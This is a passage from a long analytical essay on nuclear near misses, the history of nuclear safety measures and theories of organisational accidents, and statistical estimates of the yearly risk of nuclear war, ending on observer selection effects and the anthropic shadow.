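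Launch notification directly addresses one source of false alarms. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to announce missile tests that would extend beyond its own territory toward the other country. In 1988 they extended this to every launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched missile, with at least 24 hours' notice. Neither agreement covered the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, and although Norway gave notice of the launch, it never reached the Russian radar crew. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents signed an agreement to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would look at warning data side by side, but the centre never opened.

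### Locks and second people

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe because of an inspection rather than a near miss. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop a pilot from leaving with one. Kennedy gave the order in June 1962, four months before the Cuban crisis.

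The two-person rule guards against a disturbed or malicious individual. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Commanders were slow to accept the locks because they could block a legitimate launch as well as an unauthorized one. In the conclusion of *The Limits of Safety*, excerpted in the post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan writes that political leaders wanted weapons that would always work on command, even after a devastating attack, and would never go off otherwise. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command put its ability to launch first and kept the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles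 at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, a safeguard that the president believed was in place was missing for years, and no near miss revealed it.

### Bombers in the air

From 1961, Strategic Air Command kept B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. The flights continued after one of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro that January.

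On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares in southern Spain, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. The navy recovered another bomb from 2,850 feet of water. McNamara, still defence secretary, wanted to end the airborne alert flights, but the Joint Chiefs objected, and they compromised on four bombers a day. Two years later a fire broke out aboard one of those four. The crew bailed out and it crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland, again spreading plutonium. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, airborne alert ended the day after the crash. The air force still kept loaded bombers beside their runways until 1991.

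The Pentagon took seven years after the Goldsboro crash to end its airborne alert flights (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). By 1968 it had far more missiles in silos and submarines, so it needed the flights less. The crashes probably had more effect on when airborne alert ended than on whether it ended.

Thule also made officials look harder at the safety of the bombs. Weapons designers had usually put the odds of an accidental detonation at one in a million, often without specifying whether that was for one weapon or the whole stockpile, or for a year or a lifetime. If it was for each weapon each year, a stockpile of 30,000, roughly the American total in the late 1960s, would have about a 3 per cent chance of an accidental detonation every year.

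Engineers eventually addressed the risk of accidental detonation with simple hardware. Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* attributes the success to "isolation, incompatibility, and inoperability". A barrier isolates the firing circuit from stray electricity, and only a signal unlike anything lightning or a torn cable would produce can open it. A vital part is designed to fail early in a fire, so that the bomb stops working before the barrier fails. The Goldsboro crash had shown why this mattered, because the crash itself carried out most of the steps that a real attack would. The first bombs with all three features entered service only in the late 1970s, and older bombs stayed on alert aircraft until about 1990.

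### Fewer warheads, and fewer nuclear states than anyone expected

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the start of 2026. The great majority of the cuts came in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), although officials often credit recent arms-control agreements. Treaties gave the cuts of the 1990s a timetable and inspectors, but the end of the Cold War made them possible, and no safety institution had brought that about.

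Smaller arsenals mean fewer weapons to drop, lose or steal, and less destruction in a nuclear war. They do much less to reduce the danger of false alarms. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are still on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian. One mistaken launch order could involve hundreds of them.

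Gradual repair worked best at limiting the number of nuclear states. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might be able to build the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, argues that most of the countries that could have built it weighed the advantages and disadvantages and chose not to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did little at first to stop anyone, because it lacked effective verification and several states with weapons programmes stayed out. India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed countries that exported nuclear technology, and they drew up lists of items that needed safeguards. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them and drafted stricter rules, which 140 states have accepted. The superpowers meanwhile promised to protect allies that did without the bomb, or pressured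 them until they gave up the idea.

Nobody designed this arrangement as a whole. Exporters, alliances and inspectors each closed a gap that the others had left, which is close to what Lindblom meant by mutual adjustment. Proliferation also suited muddling through unusually well, because one more nuclear state is a serious failure that the world can survive and learn from. The people who tightened export rules after 1974 were responding to a public failure, so they didn't have to argue about how close they had come to one.

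### Arms control in 2026

Some of the repairs did not last. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein, in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended without a new agreement. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) recounts that Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, while Washington wanted an improved agreement that included China. By that account, Washington rejected a small, available step in favor of a comprehensive agreement it could not get, which is the choice Lindblom warned against.

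In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had ended their third review conference in a row without agreeing on a document.

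The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they retired long ago. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. They also point out that the two governments stopped declaring official figures when New START ended. This undid some of what the treaty had achieved, because outsiders were less able to see what either side was doing.

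### Two theories of dangerous organisations

A list of repairs cannot show whether the organisations that made them had become safe. Sagan examined this question in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using previously secret American records and comparing the predictions of two theories of accidents.

High-reliability theory grew out of work at Berkeley in the 1980s. Todd LaPorte and his colleagues noticed that some organisations doing hazardous work had far fewer accidents than expected, and went to watch air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers at work. According to Sagan's summary of the theory, reproduced in *High reliability organizations* (2019), a well-designed organisation can make up for the weaknesses of the people in it. Its leaders put safety first. It has independent backups, trains constantly, lets the people closest to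 a problem act on it, and learns from accidents and near misses.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much gloomier. He developed his theory of normal accidents from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which he blamed on the system rather than its operators. Two features make a system prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, where separate small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows so quickly and rigidly from the last that there is little time or slack to stop the process. A *Book Review* quotes Perrow on why he called these accidents normal: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He meant that the accidents come from the nature of the system, however rare they are.

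The theories disagree most sharply about backups. High-reliability theorists see a second sensor or another guard as protection, but Perrow argues that it is also another part that can fail and can interact with the rest of the system.

Sagan chose to study nuclear weapons because the case should have favoured optimists about safety. Nobody doubted that preventing an accidental nuclear war mattered, money was plentiful, and the military could drill and isolate its people in ways no civilian company could. He reasoned that if near-accidents kept happening even there, accidents would be hard to prevent anywhere.

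### Safeguards that caused alarms

He found many. Late on 25 October 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases, but a base in Wisconsin got the wrong one, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots were on their way when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar crew was running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite came into view, and the crew reported a missile heading from Cuba toward Florida. The report was cleared up after no explosion followed. Both false alarms came from precautions, one against saboteurs and the other against untested equipment.

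The most instructive of Sagan's cases involves the radar at Thule, which would have been among the first to detect a Soviet missile attack. If Thule suddenly went silent, the cause might be an attack or a broken cable. In November 1961 every line from Strategic Air Command to its warning radars went dead at once, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. A B-52 that happened to be flying near Thule made radio contact and found the base intact. Lines that were supposed to be independent had all run through one relay station, where a motor had overheated.

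Having a bomber near Thule was therefore a sensible backup, and by 1968 one routinely circled there to watch the base. The bomber that caught fire was flying this patrol. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the base and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, the radar and the bomber would both have gone off the air, and the nuclear detonation detectors would have registered the blast. Every independent check would have falsely indicated an attack. A nuclear explosion was unlikely, since the designers had tried to make sure that a crash would set off only the conventional explosives. But the planners had added the bomber to make the warning system more reliable, and apparently nobody had noticed that it could also cause a false alarm.

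Sagan later listed three other ways backups can fail to make a system safer: a shared weakness can disable them all at once, people can become less careful because they assume somebody else is watching, and an organisation that feels well protected may take bigger risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a site that keeps adding guards, and the results supported two of the three.

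### What the optimists answered

The Berkeley group objected to treating the two theories as rivals. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (Bourrier, 2011) recounts that Sagan cast them that way and labelled one optimistic and the other pessimistic. LaPorte regarded his research as a continuation of Perrow's, which Perrow denied. Perrow also suspected the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. They could reply that they had watched ordinary days, while Perrow and Sagan worked from documents written after something had gone wrong, and such documents make almost any organisation look accident-prone.

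The Berkeley research has a similar weakness, because the group chose organisations that already had excellent records. The researchers could describe what reliable organisations do, but not show that copying them would make another organisation reliable. LaPorte's colleagues never claimed to have shown this, and one of them, Gene Rochlin, thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better name for such organisations.

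Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticised both normal accident theory and high reliability theory for confusing reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its designers specified, whereas a system is safe if its parts together do no harm. At Thule, a bomber crew could have followed its orders exactly and still misled everyone.

The strongest evidence on the optimists' side is that no American weapon ever exploded by accident and no false alarm led to a launch. This record is a problem for Perrow's theory, which predicts disaster without giving a date, so no run of good years could refute it. Sagan concluded that the military had been less successful than people knew at the time, but had still performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". His cases make a good argument against counting backups as if they were independent, but a weaker argument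 that an accidental war was bound to come.

### How a near miss can teach the wrong lesson

Both theories assume that people recognise a near miss as bad news, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making, found that they often don't. In an experiment published in 2008, they asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge the manager of a fictional spacecraft project who had made several questionable decisions. Each participant read one of three endings: the mission succeeded, it failed because of a flaw the manager hadn't investigated, or the same flaw appeared but did no harm because of where the spacecraft happened to be. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but participants condemned the manager who failed and rated the one saved by luck about as highly as the one whose mission had gone smoothly.

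Another experiment in the series put participants in charge of a Mars rover and had them decide whether to drive on through bad weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to drive much more often than the others, although everyone had the same information about the odds.

Suppose each storm is known to have a 40 per cent chance of destroying a rover. The rover will survive three storms about 22 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the fourth storm will still have a 40 per cent chance of destroying it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat three safe passages as evidence that the rover is sturdier. They would be a fair reason to think it somewhat sturdier if nobody knew the odds.

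Near misses can also teach caution. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported experiments about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and oil drilling. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen took more risk afterwards, but they took more precautions when the description made it look like a disaster that almost happened. Real organisations seem to behave similarly. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

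The record of repairs fits the same pattern. The Cuban crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, who had the power to order a hotline, and they set one up quickly. The Goldsboro crash left a crater in a field but no significant contamination, and nuclear-armed bomber flights continued. They stopped only after accidents spread plutonium in Spain and then in Greenland. These are only a few cases, and money and strategy also mattered, but generals seem to have been reassured by the absence of serious harm, much as students were in laboratory studies.

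### Decades of secrecy

People could not learn from near misses they had never heard of, and several stayed hidden for decades. The American public and most scholars learned about the tactical warheads in Cuba in 1992, thirty years after the crisis, and about the quarrel over the nuclear torpedo on B-59 after forty years. Parker Jones's review of the Goldsboro bomb became public in 2013, forty-four years after he wrote it. The Advisory Board's study of the 1983 war scare stayed secret for twenty-five years. The Pentagon acknowledges 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but according to Drollette, the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks the true number is probably in the hundreds.

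Secrecy hid these events from officials as well. The submarine commanders left the B-59 incident out of their report, so the Soviet navy could hardly have changed its procedures in response. Sagan thought organisations also learn badly because the evidence from an accident is often ambiguous and the people involved want to avoid blame, which makes the reports that reach the top unreliable.

The false alarm of 9 November 1979, by contrast, leaked to the newspapers almost at once. Congress investigated, and NORAD moved its software tests to a separate site so that a simulated attack could not get into the live system again. Seven months later, an unrelated fault in a computer chip put false missiles on the screens. NORAD had properly fixed the earlier fault, but learning from incidents can do no more than that, and Perrow would expect the next fault in such a system to be a new one.

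### The hazards that repair left in place

Most of the successful repairs made nuclear weapons safer without making them much less useful for deterrence. When safety and deterrence conflicted, governments usually chose deterrence. That is why Washington and Moscow have kept the option to launch on warning despite the false alarms. Their 1994 agreement to stop aiming missiles at each other changed little, because crews could restore the targets within minutes. China may also be moving toward launch on warning. Kristensen and Korda write that it is developing an early-warning system.

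In the United States, the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. This too began as a safeguard. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be used without his express permission, which took the decision away from the generals. But the two-person rule for launch crews does not apply to the president who gives them the order. The usual defence of this arrangement is that a second person might be unreachable in the half hour before missiles land. That defence depends on a policy of launch on warning. A country that planned to absorb an attack before answering it would have time for a second opinion. Sole authority and launch on warning therefore help to keep each other in place.

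Both serve deterrence, which people using Lindblom's method were unlikely to question. Small changes to existing policy can make a dangerous arrangement safer for a very long time without anyone deciding whether to keep it. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* observes that the remedies also create new dangers. For example, a bunker that protects leaders from attack makes it harder for them to control their forces.

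The institutions learned unevenly, and fastest from failures that were public, frightening and easy to correct. This supports a limited version of premise 3, that ordinary institutions can remove particular faults, but it gives little reason to expect them to give up a risky strategy they value.

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan compared the superpowers' Cold War to a walk across thin ice and warned Russia and America against continuing "along that dangerous path forever". He wanted them to copy some newer nuclear states, which had small arsenals under civilian control and stored their warheads apart from their missiles. China and India were long the main examples of separate storage, but according to SIPRI, both may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime.

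## What decades without nuclear war say about the yearly risk

Sagan described the superpowers as being on thin ice, which leaves open how likely a nuclear war was. One measure is the yearly risk, the chance that a nuclear war begins in any given year. The simplest evidence for it is the number of years without one. The Soviet test of 1949 is a sensible starting point, because until then the United States could use the bomb without fearing nuclear retaliation. That gives 77 years up to 2026 with at least two nuclear states and no nuclear war.

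### The arithmetic of a clean record

Going 77 years without a nuclear war does not make the risk zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the risk in such cases. The estimate is the number of times the event has happened plus one, divided by the number of chances it had to happen plus two. With no wars in 77 years, this gives 1/79, or a risk of about 1.3 per cent for the next year.

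The rule assumes that before the count began, every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. Hardly anyone in 1949 can have thought a yearly risk between 80 and 90 per cent as plausible as one between 0 and 10. A common alternative gives more weight to risks near 0 and 100 per cent. It adds a half to the number of wars and one to the number of years, instead of one and two, which gives 0.5/78, or about 0.6 per cent. The two estimates use the same evidence and differ by a factor of two only because of their starting assumptions.

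The record is more useful for ruling out high risks. If the risk had been at least 3.9 per cent every year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war would have been less than 5 per cent, the level at which statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis. (Dividing three by the number of years gives roughly this threshold, here 3/77.)

The table shows how well three constant yearly risks predict the record, and what each would mean for the next century.

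| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one nuclear war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record of decades without nuclear war is about 48 times as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 5 per cent, which is strong evidence against the higher figure. But it is only twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, and that ratio would reach twenty to one only after about 330 years without nuclear war. The difference matters because a nuclear war in the next century is unlikely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent but probable at 1 per cent.

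Someone who considered the three risks equally likely in 1949 should now give them probabilities of about 66, 33 and 1 per cent. Their estimate of the chance of a nuclear war in the following hundred years would have fallen from 57 to 28 per cent. This drop supports the optimist's case, but 28 per cent is still a higher risk than most people would willingly take with their lives.

### When some years are far more dangerous than others

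The risk cannot have been the same in October 1962 as in a quiet year. If one crisis carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war (Kennedy's estimate for war of any kind was higher) and each of 76 other years carried a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance of getting through all of them was 74 per cent, and the crisis accounts for over 70 per cent of the accumulated risk. The chance of nuclear war in the next century then depends mainly on how many such crises occur. It is about 28 per cent with one crisis and about 54 per cent with three. The number of quiet years so far is a poor guide to how many crises will occur or how people will behave in them.

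Optimists sometimes point more broadly to the long peace, the absence of war between great powers since 1945. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) suggests that chance alone could have produced such a lull. It uses data on wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to simulate histories in which large wars keep starting at the same average rate. Only five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, but most of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful. The same model gives a 43 per cent chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years. Deterrence or the nuclear taboo may still have kept the peace, but 64 years are too few to show this by counting wars.

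### Galef, Ord and the sum of the near misses

The near misses seem to offer more information than the number of years without nuclear war. In December 2021 Julia Galef, host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, discussed them with Toby Ord, a philosopher who had written a book on existential risk. Galef said that, if asked about each near miss separately, she would have given many of them about a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. But there were so many that her estimates, taken together, made the absence of war look very surprising. She concluded that she might not be good at assigning such probabilities. Ord agreed that when the estimates add up to a very large total, this suggests they are wrong. He thought it extremely difficult to assign a probability to a past event once the outcome is known, and said that very little had been written about how to do it.

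If each of ten independent near misses had a 25 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.75 to the tenth power, or 5.6 per cent. If each had a 2 per cent chance, it would be 82 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about fifteen to one. The details of the false alarms from 1979 to 1995 also support the lower estimate, because officers stopped each one while several barriers were still in place.

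The calculation also assumes that the near misses were independent. Several of the most famous incidents happened on the same Saturday in October 1962, and most of these could have led to a full nuclear war only if Kennedy or Khrushchev had escalated. If both leaders were cautious enough to hold back after one incident, they would probably have held back after the next. In the extreme case, where a single hidden fact such as the leaders' temperament determines all ten outcomes, the chance of surviving all ten is 75 per cent. If the incidents fall into two groups of five, each with its own hidden fact, the chance is 56 per cent. Survival would then be unsurprising even if each estimate of 25 per cent were right.

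The two explanations for why Galef's total looked wrong have different implications for the next incident. If her estimates for individual incidents were too high, the next incident of the same kind will be less dangerous than it appears. If those estimates were right but the incidents all depended on the same two leaders, the next one could still carry a 25 per cent risk, because different people will be in charge. We cannot tell from the absence of war which explanation is correct, so we need the kind of historical evidence about barriers and leaders that earlier sections examined.

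### Breaking the path to war into steps

Another method is to split the path to nuclear war into steps and estimate how often each leads to the next. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes an early attempt by the engineer Martin Hellman, who modelled a repeat of the Cuban crisis. Hellman estimated from the historical record that events able to set off such a crisis happen about six times a century, and that a third of them do set one off. There are no historical figures for the last two steps, from the crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, so he tried probabilities between 10 and 50 per cent for each.

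Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. This 25-fold range comes entirely from the estimates for the two steps that have never happened. The other two inputs are uncertain too. Baum and colleagues point out that Hellman had only three triggering events to count, and that with slightly different luck there might have been one or five.

Baum and his co-authors, who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wanted a model that covered every important path to nuclear war. They found fourteen, in two branches. In the first branch, a state knows it is not under nuclear attack but feels threatened enough to strike first. This can begin with a crisis, a proxy war or a conventional war in which at least one of the main combatants has nuclear weapons, and the escalation can be intended or not. In the second, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack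 has begun and fires in what it thinks is retaliation. The mistake might come from a technical fault, a military exercise or even a terrorist's bomb. The yearly rate of nuclear war is then:

(serious threats per year × chance that one leads to a deliberate first strike) + (false beliefs of attack per year × chance that one leads to "retaliation")

To supply numbers for this formula, the three researchers collected 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. But they published no probability, because they would have had to judge how close each incident came to war, and experts differ widely on that. They cited the disagreement between Lewis and Tertrais as an example. They wrote that any figure would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be quite mistaken. A government can therefore use their model to find where it could reduce the risk, but not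 to learn how large the risk is.

The numbers in the formula are not independent, because when tension is high, threats and certain kinds of false alarm become more frequent and leaders become more likely to act on them. This dependence raises the risk. Suppose that in nine years out of ten there is a 1 per cent chance of a serious false alarm and a 1 per cent chance that leaders would act on it, and that in the tenth year both chances are 10 per cent. The true average risk is about 0.11 per cent a year. Averaging each chance over the ten years and then multiplying the averages gives 0.04 per cent, about a third of the correct figure.

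Expert judgement cannot reliably fill in the missing steps. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) drew on three workshops with 36 specialists and skilled forecasters. Participants read about imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each of which had already killed 25 people, and estimated the chance of each further step, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one of the Chinese scenarios, the highest estimate of the chance of all-out nuclear war was a hundred billion billion times the lowest. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied such a war after about eleven seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

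Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps, which turns moderate disagreements about each step into enormous ones about the result. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets one in ten billion. The Carnegie Endowment researchers also found no relationship between participants' fields of expertise and how likely they thought escalation was.

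### Published estimates of the yearly risk

One of the best-known estimates of the overall risk comes from Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, written for Rethink Priorities in 2019. She estimated a yearly chance of 1.1 per cent for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia. If those risks stayed constant, they would come to about 67 and 32 per cent over a hundred years.

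Rodriguez combined history, surveys of experts and forecasts, and her totals match simple averages of the figures she lists. For any nuclear war there are four:

- 1.4 per cent, because states had used nuclear weapons in one war in the 74 years since 1945
- 0.39 per cent, from a 2008 survey about nuclear wars that kill at least a million people
- 2.09 per cent, from a 2005 survey of security experts by Senator Richard Lugar
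- 0.40 per cent, from skilled forecasters in 2018

The first and third figures make up more than four fifths of the total, and they are the weakest. As Rodriguez acknowledges, the only nuclear war began when one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate. Lugar's experts estimated a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within five years and 20 per cent within ten, and both periods passed without one. Without those two figures, the average would be about 0.4 per cent a year, or 33 per cent over a century.

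Her estimate for the United States and Russia is based on three figures that differ even more: 0.9, 0.24 and 0.01 per cent. The highest comes from a 2013 model of accidental war, in which a false alarm passes through the American warning conferences to the president. That model's 90 per cent range was 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, which over a century amounts to a chance of war between 2 per cent and near certainty. Rethink Priorities warns that the final figures are "deceptively precise".

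In a larger survey five years later, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) whether nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. Spread evenly over about twenty years, those answers come to 0.26 and 0.05 per cent a year. They are lower than Rodriguez's figure for any nuclear war partly because they exclude wars in which nuclear weapons kill fewer than ten million people.

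*The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) calls it "not unreasonable" for the statistician Nate Silver to assume a yearly risk of about 0.35 per cent for a large nuclear war. In a 2026 Scientific American interview, *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*, the physicist David Gross said that experts in the last century had put the risk at 1 per cent a year. He now puts it at 2 per cent, because arms control treaties have lapsed, more countries have or want the bomb, and nuclear-armed Russia is at war in Europe.

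| Estimate | Event | Yearly risk | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Ten million nuclear deaths | 0.26% | 23% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Ten million nuclear deaths | 0.05% | 5% |
| Silver, in Katzenstein | Large nuclear war | 0.35% | 30% |
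| Gross, in Scientific American | Nuclear war | 2% | 87% |

None of these figures conflicts with the historical record. Even if the risk had been a constant 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through the 77 years without a nuclear war would have been 21 per cent, and Gross believes the risk used to be lower.

Gross gave reasons for thinking the risk had risen, but no calculation showing that it had doubled. People have also misread what his estimate implies. In the interview he told a father that his children's mean lifetime might be 35 years. At 2 per cent a year, the average wait for a war would be 50 years, and 35 years is the half-life, the time by which a war is as likely as not to have happened. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Renewed Warning* (2026) correctly gives a half-life of 34 years, but applies it to "our civilization". Scientific American's *Why game theory could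 be critical in a nuclear war* goes further and treats the half-life as the time by which human extinction is as likely as not. That follows only if any nuclear war would kill everyone. In the 2008 survey that Rodriguez used, experts thought a nuclear war that killed a million people was about 35 times as likely as one that caused extinction.

Other prominent warnings give no probability. *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (Benton, 2026) reports that a Lancet commission of 37 experts ranked those two dangers highest among 17 threats to health. The commission compared how many years of healthy life people could lose to each threat in its best and worst cases. An unlikely threat can top such a list if it would be destructive enough.

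Even the lower estimates imply a serious danger. Simon Beard, a researcher on human extinction, assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war and a 10 per cent chance that any given person would die in it. Over an 80-year life, a person would then have about a one-in-125 chance of dying in a nuclear war, which Beard compared to the risk of dying in a road accident.

Governments can also change the yearly risk. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* calculates that at 0.04 per cent a year, the chance of nuclear use by 2100 would be one in 33, whereas at 1 per cent it would be more likely than not. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues thought that six modest policies could together halve the risk of catastrophe by 2045. The two most popular were a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis and a review by each nuclear state of how its weapons might go off by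 mistake. Both are the kind of small repair that Lindblom favoured, but the experts gave each only a 15 per cent chance of happening.

### Forecasts of disaster that failed

People who expected nuclear war were often far more certain than any of these estimates justify. Katzenstein writes that experts in the late 1940s thought human civilisation might not survive much longer. In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or the creation of a single world government with a monopoly on major weapons. None of them did. C. P. Snow's 1960 prediction of a "mathematical certainty" failed sooner, although the nuclear powers had not disarmed as he demanded.

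These failed predictions are good evidence for the optimists. Snow was roughly 99 per cent sure of a nuclear war within ten years, which implies a yearly risk of about 37 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be less than one in a quadrillion. Snow and Russell were intelligent and well informed, and they made the same kind of mistake, which is a reason to discount confident predictions of catastrophe from similar people today, particularly when those predictions assume that governments will fail to adapt.

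Forecasts that gave a modest probability are much harder to fault. In autumn 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of this happening in the next twelve months at 16 per cent. A few weeks later another group, Good Judgment, put it at 5 per cent, according to a collection of forecasts in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Russia did not use one. Good Judgment had given that outcome 95 per cent and Samotsvety 84 per cent, so the result favours Good Judgment by a ratio of only 1.13 to one.

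Some warnings are never tested. The Carnegie Endowment researchers cite a report that American intelligence agencies saw a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew instead, so nobody learned whether the agencies were right.

It is also easier to collect failed predictions of war than failed predictions of peace, because anyone who predicts peace looks right every year until a war breaks out, even if the yearly risk was 1 per cent all along. Soon after the Cuban crisis, the film director Stanley Kubrick asked Schelling how a nuclear war might plausibly start, and Katzenstein reports that Schelling could not think of a way.

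The failed predictions of Snow and Russell are therefore a fair reply to people who call an AI catastrophe nearly certain. They are a much weaker reply to someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent, because even if that estimate is exactly right, a takeover probably won't happen.

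## Whether survivors can trust their own record

The 77 years without a nuclear war might be worth very little as evidence of safety. If a nuclear war in 1962 had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count the years of peace, so anyone who counts them will find that no such war happened, however dangerous the Cold War was. Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war nonetheless treat those years as ordinary evidence, like 77 coin tosses that never came up heads.

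An observer selection effect is a bias that arises because only survivors are there to examine the record. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the example of hedge funds in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Funds that do badly quietly disappear, so most of the funds people hear about seem to beat the market.

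*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that planet-sterilising cosmic disasters are rare. Even if such disasters struck a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still live on one of the few planets that had escaped. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked at when the Earth formed instead of how long it has survived. If disasters were frequent, nearly all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that such disasters happen less often than about once in a billion years. They noted that this limit does not cover dangers humans create, such as nuclear annihilation.

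### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave the effect its best-known name in *Anthropic Shadow*. "Anthropic" here means related to the existence of observers, and the shadow is the set of histories that nobody could find in their own past. *Anthropic Shadow* argues that if a catastrophe tends to destroy observers, people who estimate its risk from how often it has happened will systematically underestimate it.

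Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, had already derived the formula behind this claim. Let P be the chance that the catastrophe happens during some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it if it does. Then:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

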